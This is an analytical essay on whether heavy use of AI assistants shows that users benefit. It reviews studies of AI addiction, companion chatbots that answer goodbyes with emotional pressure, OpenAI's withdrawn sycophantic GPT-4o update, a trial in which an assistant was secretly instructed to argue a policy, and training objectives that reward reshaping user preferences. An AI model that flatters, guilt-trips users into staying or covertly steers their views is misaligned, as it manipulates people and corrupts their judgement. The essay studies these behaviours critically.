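The questionnaires are part of the problem. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, researchers often take their criteria from the DSM-5 or from work on gaming and social media. Many rely on six components of behavioural addiction: salience (how much the activity dominates someone's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. People can easily report such signs. At the start of the phone experiment, 84% of participants said they often or always experienced at least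 one sign classed as moderate addiction, and 41% at least one classed as severe, but only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

A score for dependence on AI can similarly include people who are just getting good use from it. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes a study in which chatbot dependence had no significant overall link with mental well-being, though people who mainly used chatbots to find information reported more favourable outcomes. Newer scales try to separate dependency from other responses to AI. One of them, the AI Attachment Scale, was tested on 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, according to Research@SMU (2026). Andree Hartanto's team at SMU has developed a separate scale for dependency, because without good measures researchers can't tell whether they are studying attachment, dependency, trust or plain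 liking.

Other researchers think the evidence already justifies talking about addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study that checked 334 Reddit posts for the six components. Some posters couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or said it had damaged their work or relationships. One described chest pain when not chatting. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive use within a behavioural addiction framework, partly because of rare reports of psychotic symptoms in vulnerable users.

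Posts like these can't show how common the problem is, because people who are coping well have little reason to write them, and no clinician examined the people who did. Some of the distress they describe may also be grief over a loss rather than withdrawal. When Replika removed its erotic role play, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. But *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response to losing a source of support.

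The objection's first premise is about heavy users in general, so critics can still challenge it without proving that AI addiction is a distinct or common disorder. The premise is false of any adult who has sincerely tried to stop, failed repeatedly, and lost a job or a friendship as a result. The Reddit posts make it likely that such people exist, and their continued use is poor evidence that they benefit.

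### Heavy use without a disorder

The criteria are less useful for other users. The student who learns less because an assistant does his coursework has never tried to stop and gets good marks, so he meets almost none of the criteria. The lonely man puts his evenings with the assistant ahead of most other things, but he can control his use and doesn't want to change. Neither has a disorder, though either might be better off using the assistant less.

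Long hours may still be a reason to ask whether someone's use has become a problem. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which longer chatbot sessions were associated with problematic use, which was in turn associated with loneliness. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show which came first, but it suggests that a long session matters mainly when the user has lost control of it. Some products make losing control more likely by delaying a user's exit.

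A loss of control also doesn't show that a product does someone more harm than good. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems with social media cost each American user about $4.62 every three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year in total. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. Those estimates are based on how much money people would accept to give up the platforms, so the doubts about such sums apply to them too. But the woman could likewise benefit more from the assistant than she is harmed by overusing it. If the first hour of each evening helps her and the next four leave her exhausted, a lock she can't bypass might serve her better than losing the assistant altogether.

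## Manipulation and preferences the assistant helped to form

Suppose the lonely man moves his evening conversations to a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. He talks about his divorce for an hour and feels better for it. When he says goodnight, the chatbot answers "You're leaving already?", and he stays for another twenty minutes. He could easily be both a satisfied customer and a victim of manipulation, though arguments about revealed preference often treat such a man as only one or the other. The hour may have been the best part of his day, even if he stayed the extra twenty minutes only because leaving had begun to feel rude.

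Heavy use has other causes. A user may open the app out of habit, or because it is two in the morning and everyone they could call is asleep. Another may use an assistant all day because a manager counts log-ins.

Stored history is harder to classify. After a year, the app holds everything the man has told it, so it can answer him better than a new one could, but this also makes it harder for him to leave. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites research on online services arguing that people lose bargaining power when they can't take their data elsewhere. If the man stays, we learn that he prefers his app to starting again with a competitor, but not which he would have preferred after a year with each.

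Manipulation can leave the value of a product intact and still weaken the evidence for it. Suppose that half the people who say goodnight would benefit from talking for longer. After a neutral goodbye, 40% of them stay anyway, along with 10% of the others, so four in five of those who stay benefit. Now suppose that a plea raises both rates by 40 percentage points, to 80% and 50%. Many more people stay, but only 62% of them benefit. (These numbers are invented.)

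### Hidden, faulty and careless influence

Manipulation is influence that gets round a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about what that involves. Three replies from an assistant illustrate the differences. In one it praises a weak business plan, in another it reminds a user to practise Spanish, as she asked it to, and in the third it pleads, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

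Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. Flattery fits this definition because it works only while the user takes it for an honest opinion. The reminder is not manipulation in this sense, since the user knows what it is for. The plea is a difficult case for this definition because nothing about it seems hidden. Even its commercial purpose may not be hidden, since many users probably guess that the company wants them to stay, and the plea may work on them anyway.

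Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) handles the plea better. Noggle says a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. The flatterer wants the user to believe something false, and the plea is meant to make the user feel guilty when they have nothing to feel guilty about. A reminder to practise is fine because it draws attention to something the user has reason to care about. But Noggle's account applies only if there is a manipulator with intentions, and perhaps nobody at the company wrote the plea or wanted anyone to feel guilty.

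Michael Klenk's account, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), requires less for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk says manipulators want their influence to work and don't care whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. This describes a company that tries many versions of a reply and keeps whichever brings the most people back. But the Spanish reminder also seems to count as manipulation if the company kept it only because it brought people back, even though the user asked for it and it does her good.

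I think Klenk's account is the most useful for judging how a company chooses its replies, and Noggle's for judging the replies themselves. The revealed-preference objection depends on a slightly different question, which is whether the influence would have worked just as well on someone who was better off leaving. If so, a user's decision to stay is weak evidence about whether staying was good for them.

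### What companion apps say to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave. They audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

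On five of the apps, chatbots answered an average of 37.4% of farewells with emotional pressure to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a treat the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never did this. The audit doesn't show who was responsible. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the pressure came from developers' instructions or from training.

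They then ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a prewritten farewell and received one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages, over 14 times as many. The other four appeals, including the plea quoted above, also increased use.

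The "one more thing" reply made people curious, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was being polite. The usual measures would count even a reply like "You can't stop me" as increased engagement.

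The experiment has limits. A minute and a half is short, and the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so those who stayed may not have wanted to leave. But the "one more thing" reply contains no information, and would have made people curious whether or not anything worth hearing came next. The extra messages are therefore very weak evidence that the extra conversation was worth having.

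In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 for a chatbot that grabbed the user by the arm, 46 for a neutral one, and 43 for "one more thing". So the most effective reply didn't make people more likely to say they would leave, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Perhaps they minded it no more than a cliffhanger at the end of a television episode, which would give the objection some support. Even so, a company can't rely on departures to detect when a reply has raised use without raising value.

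### The update that users preferred

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 raised use more subtly, by being agreeable throughout the conversation. It had done well on users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use in tests, and the company released it although some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. The company later admitted the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

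Those user tests could not distinguish deserved praise from flattery. People like to hear that their business plan is good whether or not it is, and they may come back the next day in either case. A tester can tell the difference by submitting a plan she knows is bad.

The objection would apply to a company that overruled its users whenever its staff disliked a model's tone. The episode supports the narrower conclusion that users' approval is weak evidence about any quality an assistant can easily fake.

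Altman also found the version that OpenAI restored too sycophantic, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by restoring an even earlier version. People who returned to it every day may have come for help with their code, for the compliments or for both, and counting their visits doesn't show which.

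### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an assistant that secretly argued for a policy would change many minds, as we might expect if assistants could easily get round people's judgement. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

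The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued openly, and this moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to raise the subject heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than other people did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

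These results support the objection, since they suggest that covert influence is harder than many people fear and that users partly notice it. But the users did not send significantly fewer messages, perhaps because the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week.

The result also depends on the subject. Basic income rarely comes up in conversations with an assistant, whereas every conversation ends and nearly every request gives the assistant a chance to flatter. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant, and told some of the assistants to present it favourably. People who talked to those assistants came to view social media more positively by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of this remained three weeks later. An assistant that often talks about itself, or about how well it understands the user, has similar opportunities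 to change how people feel about using it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with warmer models raised people's interest in future AI companionship, although nobody had argued for it.

### When use changes what people want

Suppose that in January the lonely man would rate an evening with his brother at 8 and an evening with the assistant at 5. He spends most of the spring with the assistant, and by June he rates them at 4 and 6. If a developer asks him in June, he will say that his evenings are well spent. He would have said the same if he had spent the spring with his brother and his tastes had not changed. Either way, he would end up preferring the kind of evening he had been having, so his choices in June can't be neutral evidence about which would have been better.

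Considered approval has the same weakness. The man can be away from the product, well informed and calm, and still judge by standards that the product helped to form.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust to what people can get, without those people choosing the change and usually without their noticing it. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that the fox's contentment doesn't show that it is no worse off without the grapes. He contrasts adaptive preferences with those of people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

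The lonely man's preference could be adaptive if his friends drifted away after the divorce and he then decided that people were tiring. It could also be learned, if he had tried both kinds of evening and liked the assistant better. Elster suggests that we can tell the two apart because adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change back, while learned preferences tend to last. If the man's brother moved into the next street and the man quickly lost interest in the assistant, we would suspect that his preference had been adaptive.

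#### A month of personal conversations

Some evidence suggests that ordinary use changes where people want to turn for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further result from the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT. Participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Before and after, the researchers asked whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a human or an AI.

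| Subject of the daily conversations | Preference for AI | Preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Rose by 11.6% | Fell by 10.3% |
| Anything they liked | Rose by 9.5% | Fell by 5.4% |
| Not personal | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely. They compare it to a friendship at work in which two coworkers start by sharing a task, one mentions a problem at home, and the other responds kindly. Soon they confide in each other and confide less in other people. The figures measure stated preferences, so they don't show that anyone stopped calling their friends.

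Shi and colleagues think that preferences shift partly because people discover that AI gives better support than they expected. This is learning, which fits the objection's second premise well. But people who confide less in their friends may also get less practice at confiding, and their friendships may weaken. If a man chooses the assistant over a friend this year, the two friends may become more distant. He may then be correct to choose the assistant next year, even though his earlier choice helped cause that distance.

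#### Objectives that can change the preferences they serve

A developer who trains an assistant to satisfy its users faces this problem in a precise form. Let θₜ stand for a user's preferences at time *t*, and *r*(*x*ₜ, θₜ) for how well the assistant's behaviour *x*ₜ satisfies them. A natural objective is to maximise the total,

Σ *r*(*x*ₜ, θₜ).

If the assistant's behaviour also affects later values of θ, the assistant can increase the total either by serving the user's preferences better or by changing them into ones that are easier to serve. In the example, an evening with the assistant scored 5 by the man's January tastes and 6 by his June tastes, so training would reward the change even if no one intended it.

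Scoring everything by his January preferences would remove that reward, but it would also penalize an assistant that taught him to love chess. Scoring by his June preferences would reward any influence that had succeeded in changing them. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

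Measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't necessarily help. After withdrawing its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it also gives users more time to adjust their standards to the product.

### Why teachers and friends are different

Teachers and friends also change what people want. A piano teacher may lead an adult pupil who likes only film music to love Bach, and the pupil will be grateful by standards the teacher gave her. If that made her gratitude worthless as evidence that she benefited, we could hardly trust anyone's judgement about anything, since other people helped to form all our tastes.

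This reply shows that causing a preference isn't enough to discredit it. Profiting from it isn't enough either, because the piano teacher charges for lessons.

I would also ask whether the influence would still work if the person had it explained to them. The teacher can tell her pupil exactly how she hopes to change the pupil's taste without weakening her influence, whereas flattery usually stops working once the user knows that everyone gets the same compliments. I would also ask whether the person can still judge the alternatives and choose them. A good teacher leaves her pupil better able to hear what is wrong with a performance, including the teacher's own, and doesn't make it harder for the pupil to go back to film music.

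By these tests, an assistant that gets a user interested in chess has probably done nothing wrong. The changes that Shi and colleagues describe are less clear. They propose that companies warn new users that talking to an AI may make them less inclined to seek support from people. If users read the warning, kept talking to the AI and stayed close to their friends, their new preference would deserve about as much trust as the pupil's love of Bach. We should be more doubtful if they lost touch with their friends, even if they said they were content.

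### GPT-4o, removed and restored

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts under the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and then restored GPT-4o for paying users. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, with 6% doing both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't represent users in general.

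The protest can be read as users defending something valuable. One user in Lai's sample described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Wu analysed 61,846 posts from the following months and found that 28% of those giving a reason cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth.

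Alternatively, the product may have created the attachment that made people want it back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Someone in Lai's sample wrote about a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." If a company counts such posts as a reason to keep a model, it will find it hardest to withdraw the models that create the strongest attachments, whatever else they do to people. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) adds that companies may keep older models running to avoid a backlash, even when those models have known safety weaknesses.

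OpenAI then tried to satisfy both groups. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate whatever users said, and Stanford psychiatrists working with the group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold. In September OpenAI confirmed that it sometimes switched emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the company began letting users choose a friendlier personality.

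OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. This low usage is weak evidence of users' preferences. If the percentage refers to all users, most of them couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

People's behaviour after trying the alternatives is more informative than their grief or petitions. Subscribers could use GPT-4o and its successors side by side for six months, and #keep4o posts still peaked around the final retirement. That slightly favours the first reading, since these users could compare the models. But their attachment could also have grown during those months.

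Some people kept part of what they valued in an AI companion when the model changed. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed posts in a Reddit community. After updates, some users rebuilt their companions by writing instructions for the new model or moving to another company's assistant. These users apparently valued, in part, a shared history and a character they had helped to create. Five of the 13 interviewees had human partners, so not all of them lacked other people to talk to.

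Both readings can be true of the same person. A model may have really helped someone with their anxiety, while its flattery also made it hard to give up. OpenAI would then have had good reasons both to change the model and to do so gradually. Users also had a complaint that doesn't depend on either reading. One compared the company to a tyrannical parent who says "No, you don't know what you want." If OpenAI had helped to cause the attachment, it had a further reason to warn people and give them a way to keep what they could, as Lai recommends.

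Posting declined after February. Some of those who stopped may have found an assistant they liked better, and others may have stopped wanting a model they could no longer have. In either case, OpenAI's records would show a former GPT-4o user who now opens a newer model every day.

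## Which standard should guide an assistant's objective

Developers can't wait for researchers to agree on what heavy use shows, because every training run already rewards some replies over others. *Are you the customer, or the product?*, by the AI safety non-profit LawZero, describes a user who wants to quit his job and day-trade after three profitable months. An assistant could ask what his gut tells him about the risk and offer a daily check-in, or it could praise his discipline and tell him to go for it. It would be more useful to explain that three months is too short to tell skill from luck, and to ask about his losses, fees and savings.

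A developer that rewards long conversations will tend to get the check-in, and one that rewards immediate approval will tend to get the praise. Rewarding the useful reply takes more work, because someone has to find out whether the advice was good.

### Five candidates

If the objective is use, the developer rewards the assistant for minutes, messages or return visits, or releases whichever version produces the most. An assistant can raise these figures by being helpful, but also by leaving questions open, making mistakes that take another message to fix, or making it awkward to say goodbye.

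Flattery and confident answers that the user cannot check both raise satisfaction after each response, as measured by ratings and comparisons.

To train on considered approval, a developer could ask a sample of users some weeks later which conversations had been worthwhile, train a second model to predict their answers, and reward the assistant for replies that the second model scores highly. The assistant might learn to exploit the second model's mistakes instead of helping people, or to end dull conversations warmly so that users remember them as better than they were. The survey would also miss many of the people who disliked the product most, because they would have stopped using it.

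To target measured welfare, the developer would give different versions to randomly chosen users, ask about things like mood, sleep and loneliness, and release the version whose users did best. Averages from routine surveys would be much easier to game than a trial. Suppose 900 users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and another 100 rate theirs at 2, for an average of 6.5. If the assistant drives away the unhappy 100, the average rises to 7 although nobody is better off. A trial that follows everyone who started it prevents this, but the developer still chooses the questions.

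The last candidate is the user's stated aims, with a separate rule that blocks seriously harmful replies. Users state these aims in each request and as standing goals, such as "stop me at midnight". Human or AI graders reward replies that serve them. An assistant could game this standard by coaxing users into aims it can easily meet, and a developer could do the same by offering a list of easy goals when users sign up.

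| Standard | Programmer | Lonely man | Woman who can't cut back | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Keep her in the assistant, even if fixes take longer | Make the evenings longer | Keep her talking past midnight | Make his coursework depend on the assistant |
| Satisfaction after each answer | Write code that looks right | Be warm and agreeable | Give replies she likes at the time | Write polished essays |
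| Considered approval | Write code she can still maintain next year | Depends on what he thinks months later | Help her stop at midnight | Depends on whether he has sat the exam yet |
| Measured welfare | Change little, unless the long days wear her out | Encourage him to see his brother, if trials show that this helps | Help her stop at midnight | Make him try first, if learning counts as welfare |
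| Stated aims, with a bar on serious harm | Finish the job she describes | Keep him company | Keep to the limit she set in advance | Do the coursework, unless he says he wants to learn |

The choice of standard matters least for the programmer, since working code would meet almost any of them, but it matters a great deal for the lonely man and the student, whose stated aims might conflict with the results of a welfare trial.

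Stated aims are difficult to apply to the woman because she asks for one thing at noon and another at midnight. A developer could adopt the rule from the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which changes to a limit took effect only the next day. This rule favours what she asks for at noon, but she would know about it when she set the limit, and she could still remove the limit by deciding a day ahead.

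### Whether use is neutral

An objective based on use favours some users over others, even though a developer can count visits without any theory of what makes an evening good. Someone who accepts the revealed-preference objection may nonetheless think it is the one objective that doesn't require the developer to judge what is good for people.

Suppose 90 people use an assistant for half an hour a day and ten use it for five hours. The 90 account for 45 hours and the ten for 50. The developer tests a chattier version, and the heavy users spend 20% longer with it while everyone else spends 15% less time. Total use rises from 95 hours to about 98, so the chattier version wins on that measure. Yet nine out of ten users used the assistant less, which by the objection's own logic suggests they like the new version less.

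Counting people who return, instead of hours, would fix that problem, but it would not make the objective neutral, because the developer would still shape the options users choose between. The woman can decide whether to open the assistant tonight, but she can't choose the version that would have let her go at midnight if the developer discarded it for producing fewer visits. Competition between companies helps if they train for different things and tell people so, but much less if they all reward return visits.

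So a developer that rewards use has also made a choice for its users. A defender of this approach can reply that the choice is more modest than deciding how people should spend their evenings. That is a fair objection to ambitious welfare targets, but a weaker one to an objective based on users' own aims.

### AI tutors and learning

The student visits his assistant often and likes its essays, so a developer could not tell from his use or ratings that he is learning less. The developer would have to compare him with similar students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American university. They randomly chose which instructors' classes would get an AI tutor. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final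 grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the course's online activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

A conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gives more detail. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, though this estimate is statistically less certain. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others. In nearly three-quarters of their requests to the tutor, students asked for information, explanations or solutions, while in only 0.7% they asked for feedback on their own work. A developer that trained an assistant on these requests would teach it to supply answers.

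But using the tutor probably did not cause the fall in grades. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came through these users, their grades would have had to fall by roughly 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), which would take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. Perhaps access changed the courses in some other way, or the instructors who got the tutor happened to differ from those who didn't. Only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guides students towards an answer, so the trial was also a poor test of tutoring that makes students do the work. The result gives developers a reason to measure learning, but it is weak evidence about a student who uses an assistant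 for everything.

A larger trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, with about 7,200 students in total. Many built coaches that asked questions or tools that gave extra practice, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, or 0.26 when the researchers analysed classes instead of individual students. Course engagement and satisfaction in end-of-term evaluations did not change detectably, and both estimates were slightly negative. Anyone choosing tools by engagement or satisfaction would therefore have had no reason to keep the ones that improved learning.

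However, those evaluations covered the whole course. In a separate end-of-course survey, 16 times as many students thought the AI tools had improved the course as thought they had made it worse. Fewer than half of the students answered, but the result is encouraging for considered approval. Students who looked back on the term and judged the tools themselves gave a better indication of the tools' effects than general satisfaction scores did.

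Tutors that ask questions don't always help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor whose operators had set it to coach students instead of giving them answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as they do when students use the same practice website without the tutor. The students didn't want the tutor's questions, according to *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026). A developer aiming to increase use would have dropped the questions, and in this case the students might have lost little.

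### The case against aiming at welfare

A developer who wants to measure welfare must first decide what it is. Suppose that longer evenings with the assistant raise the lonely man's mood by 0.2 standard deviations and reduce his contact with other people by 0.1. If the company gives mood a weight of *w* and contact a weight of 1 − *w*, the evenings change his welfare score by

0.2*w* − 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.3*w* − 0.1.

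The assistant should therefore encourage longer evenings if *w* is above one-third and discourage them if it is below. A hedonist and someone who believes in an objective list of goods would choose different weights, and the company cannot learn from a trial which of them is right.

Measurement is also slow and noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, a trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. That is about 175 people per group for a difference of 0.3, 1,570 for 0.1, and almost 6,300 for 0.05. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many, but it would still have to wait a month to measure an effect that takes a month to appear. The Maryland tutoring trial took a term. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the university's provost had asked Liu to study the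 tutor before offering it to all 40,000 students, so institutions will sometimes wait that long. An AI company that tests several versions of a model at once may find waiting much harder.

A welfare target would require unusually personal data. To learn whether the lonely man is better off, a developer has to ask about his sleep, friendships and state of mind, or infer them from what he types. Many people already tell an assistant these things, but a welfare target would give the company a reason to collect them systematically and keep them for months. If the company also sells advertising, it has an obvious commercial use for a record of who is lonely.

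The company's scale also matters. A friend who wrongly thinks that the man should get out more bothers one person, but a company that builds the same mistake into its assistant may put mild pressure on millions of people who are content to be alone, and most of them won't know it is happening. OpenAI describes a similar worry about the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one that it wants models to pursue independently. If it trained models to obey instructions only when they fitted its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

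Perhaps the hardest problem is that the company has an interest in how welfare is defined. A company that sells AI companions could define welfare as mood during the conversation and claim that its product makes people happier, even if, like the warm models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it had no detectable effect on their emotional health. Another company, afraid of lawsuits, might define welfare as the absence of risk and train its assistant to refer every sad user to a therapist. Measures of use are at least openly commercial, whereas a welfare score designed by the company could make the same commercial choices look like concern for users.

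### Welfare as the user's own goal, a limit or advice

These are strong reasons against training an assistant to maximise one company's welfare score, but they don't apply equally to every way of taking welfare into account.

A developer can let users define the assistant's objective. The lonely man might say he wants to feel less alone this winter, or to be back on good terms with his brother, and the assistant could work towards either. The developer then doesn't have to choose between theories of welfare, and it needs only the information relevant to users' stated goals. But many people never change a setting, so the developer still has to decide how the assistant treats users who state no goal. The product can also change people's goals, as it changed the lonely man's tastes between January and June.

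A company could also use welfare only as a limit, releasing whichever version it liked unless a trial showed that the version caused serious harm, such as lost jobs or suicidal thoughts. People who disagree about what makes a life good mostly agree that these things are bad, and a trial with volunteers would avoid collecting data on everyone. But a product could stay within this limit and still leave users with almost no benefit, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

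Finally, the assistant can give advice that the user may refuse. At midnight it could remind the woman of the limit she set, and it could tell the student once that he may struggle in the exam. Mill would allow this even if they didn't want to hear it. Advice won't be enough for someone who refuses it every night and regrets that every morning, which is why the woman might prefer a lock. Reminders can also turn into nagging, or into pressure that the user can't easily recognise.

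A developer could combine these ideas by using different standards at different stages. In training, it would reward replies that serve the user's stated aims. It would then choose between finished versions by asking users, weeks later, what had been worthwhile, and would not release a version if a trial found serious harm. Considered approval is safer for choosing between versions than as a training signal. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score, so the model is likely to end up exploiting any flaw in the measure. Choosing between ten finished versions carries much less of this risk.

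Under this arrangement, the assistant does the coursework for a student who only wants it done. That seems right for an adult who has heard the warning, even if he learns less.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

The two companies' published rules already combine respect for users' choices with concern for their welfare. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It says that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest.

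Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to considered approval. Their example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. They would respond differently to someone who had said they wanted to improve their skills. They also say that when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. By this standard, an assistant would write the programmer's code for her, and it would talk with the lonely man and perhaps ask about his brother.

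Claude usually can't ask people what they think months later, so it has to guess what they would endorse, and it could be wrong about a student who has said nothing about learning. Askell and colleagues suggest drawing on common human wisdom, including that flattery and encouraging isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful. That narrows the guess, but Claude still can't infer from it whether this particular student would rather learn or have his weekends free.

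OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more weight to instructions. It describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users, and aims to maximise their autonomy where this is safe and feasible. The assistant may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". It must not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In a later explanation, the company says it intends to optimise replies for user benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this standard requires someone to decide which time is beneficial.

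One rule in the October 2025 version goes further than respect for choice. The assistant may not engage in any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This is a root-level rule, so it is in effect a welfare limit that users can't waive. The assistant may keep the lonely man company, but it may not tell him that it understands him better than his friends ever could, even if he asks it to. OpenAI can reply that the rule restricts only its own product, and that the man remains free to use another.

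The rule may also be harder to satisfy than it looks. In the study by Shi and colleagues, personal conversations with ChatGPT made people less keen to confide in humans. If that counts as undermining their desire for human contact, a polite and helpful assistant could break the rule even if no single reply was wrong. OpenAI would have to look for such an effect over weeks.

Rules like these affect behaviour only as far as training gets models to follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give a possible example. In September 2025 the company added the section of the Model Spec that bars the assistant from pursuing other objectives. Six months later it updated a model to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which can draw a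 user into another message. The company did not explain where the phrases came from, but one would expect them from an assistant that had learned to prolong conversations.

### An argument against preferences as the aim

Under all five candidates except measured welfare, the assistant tries to find out what users want or approve of and then supply it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong aim for AI systems. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and concludes that AI should match the preferences of one or more people.

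Part of the argument against relying on preferences is that they leave out the reasons behind them. A lonely man and a tired nurse may both prefer an evening with the assistant to an evening out, he because he fears rejection and she because she has talked to people all day. Their rankings are the same, but a good friend would respond differently to each of them.

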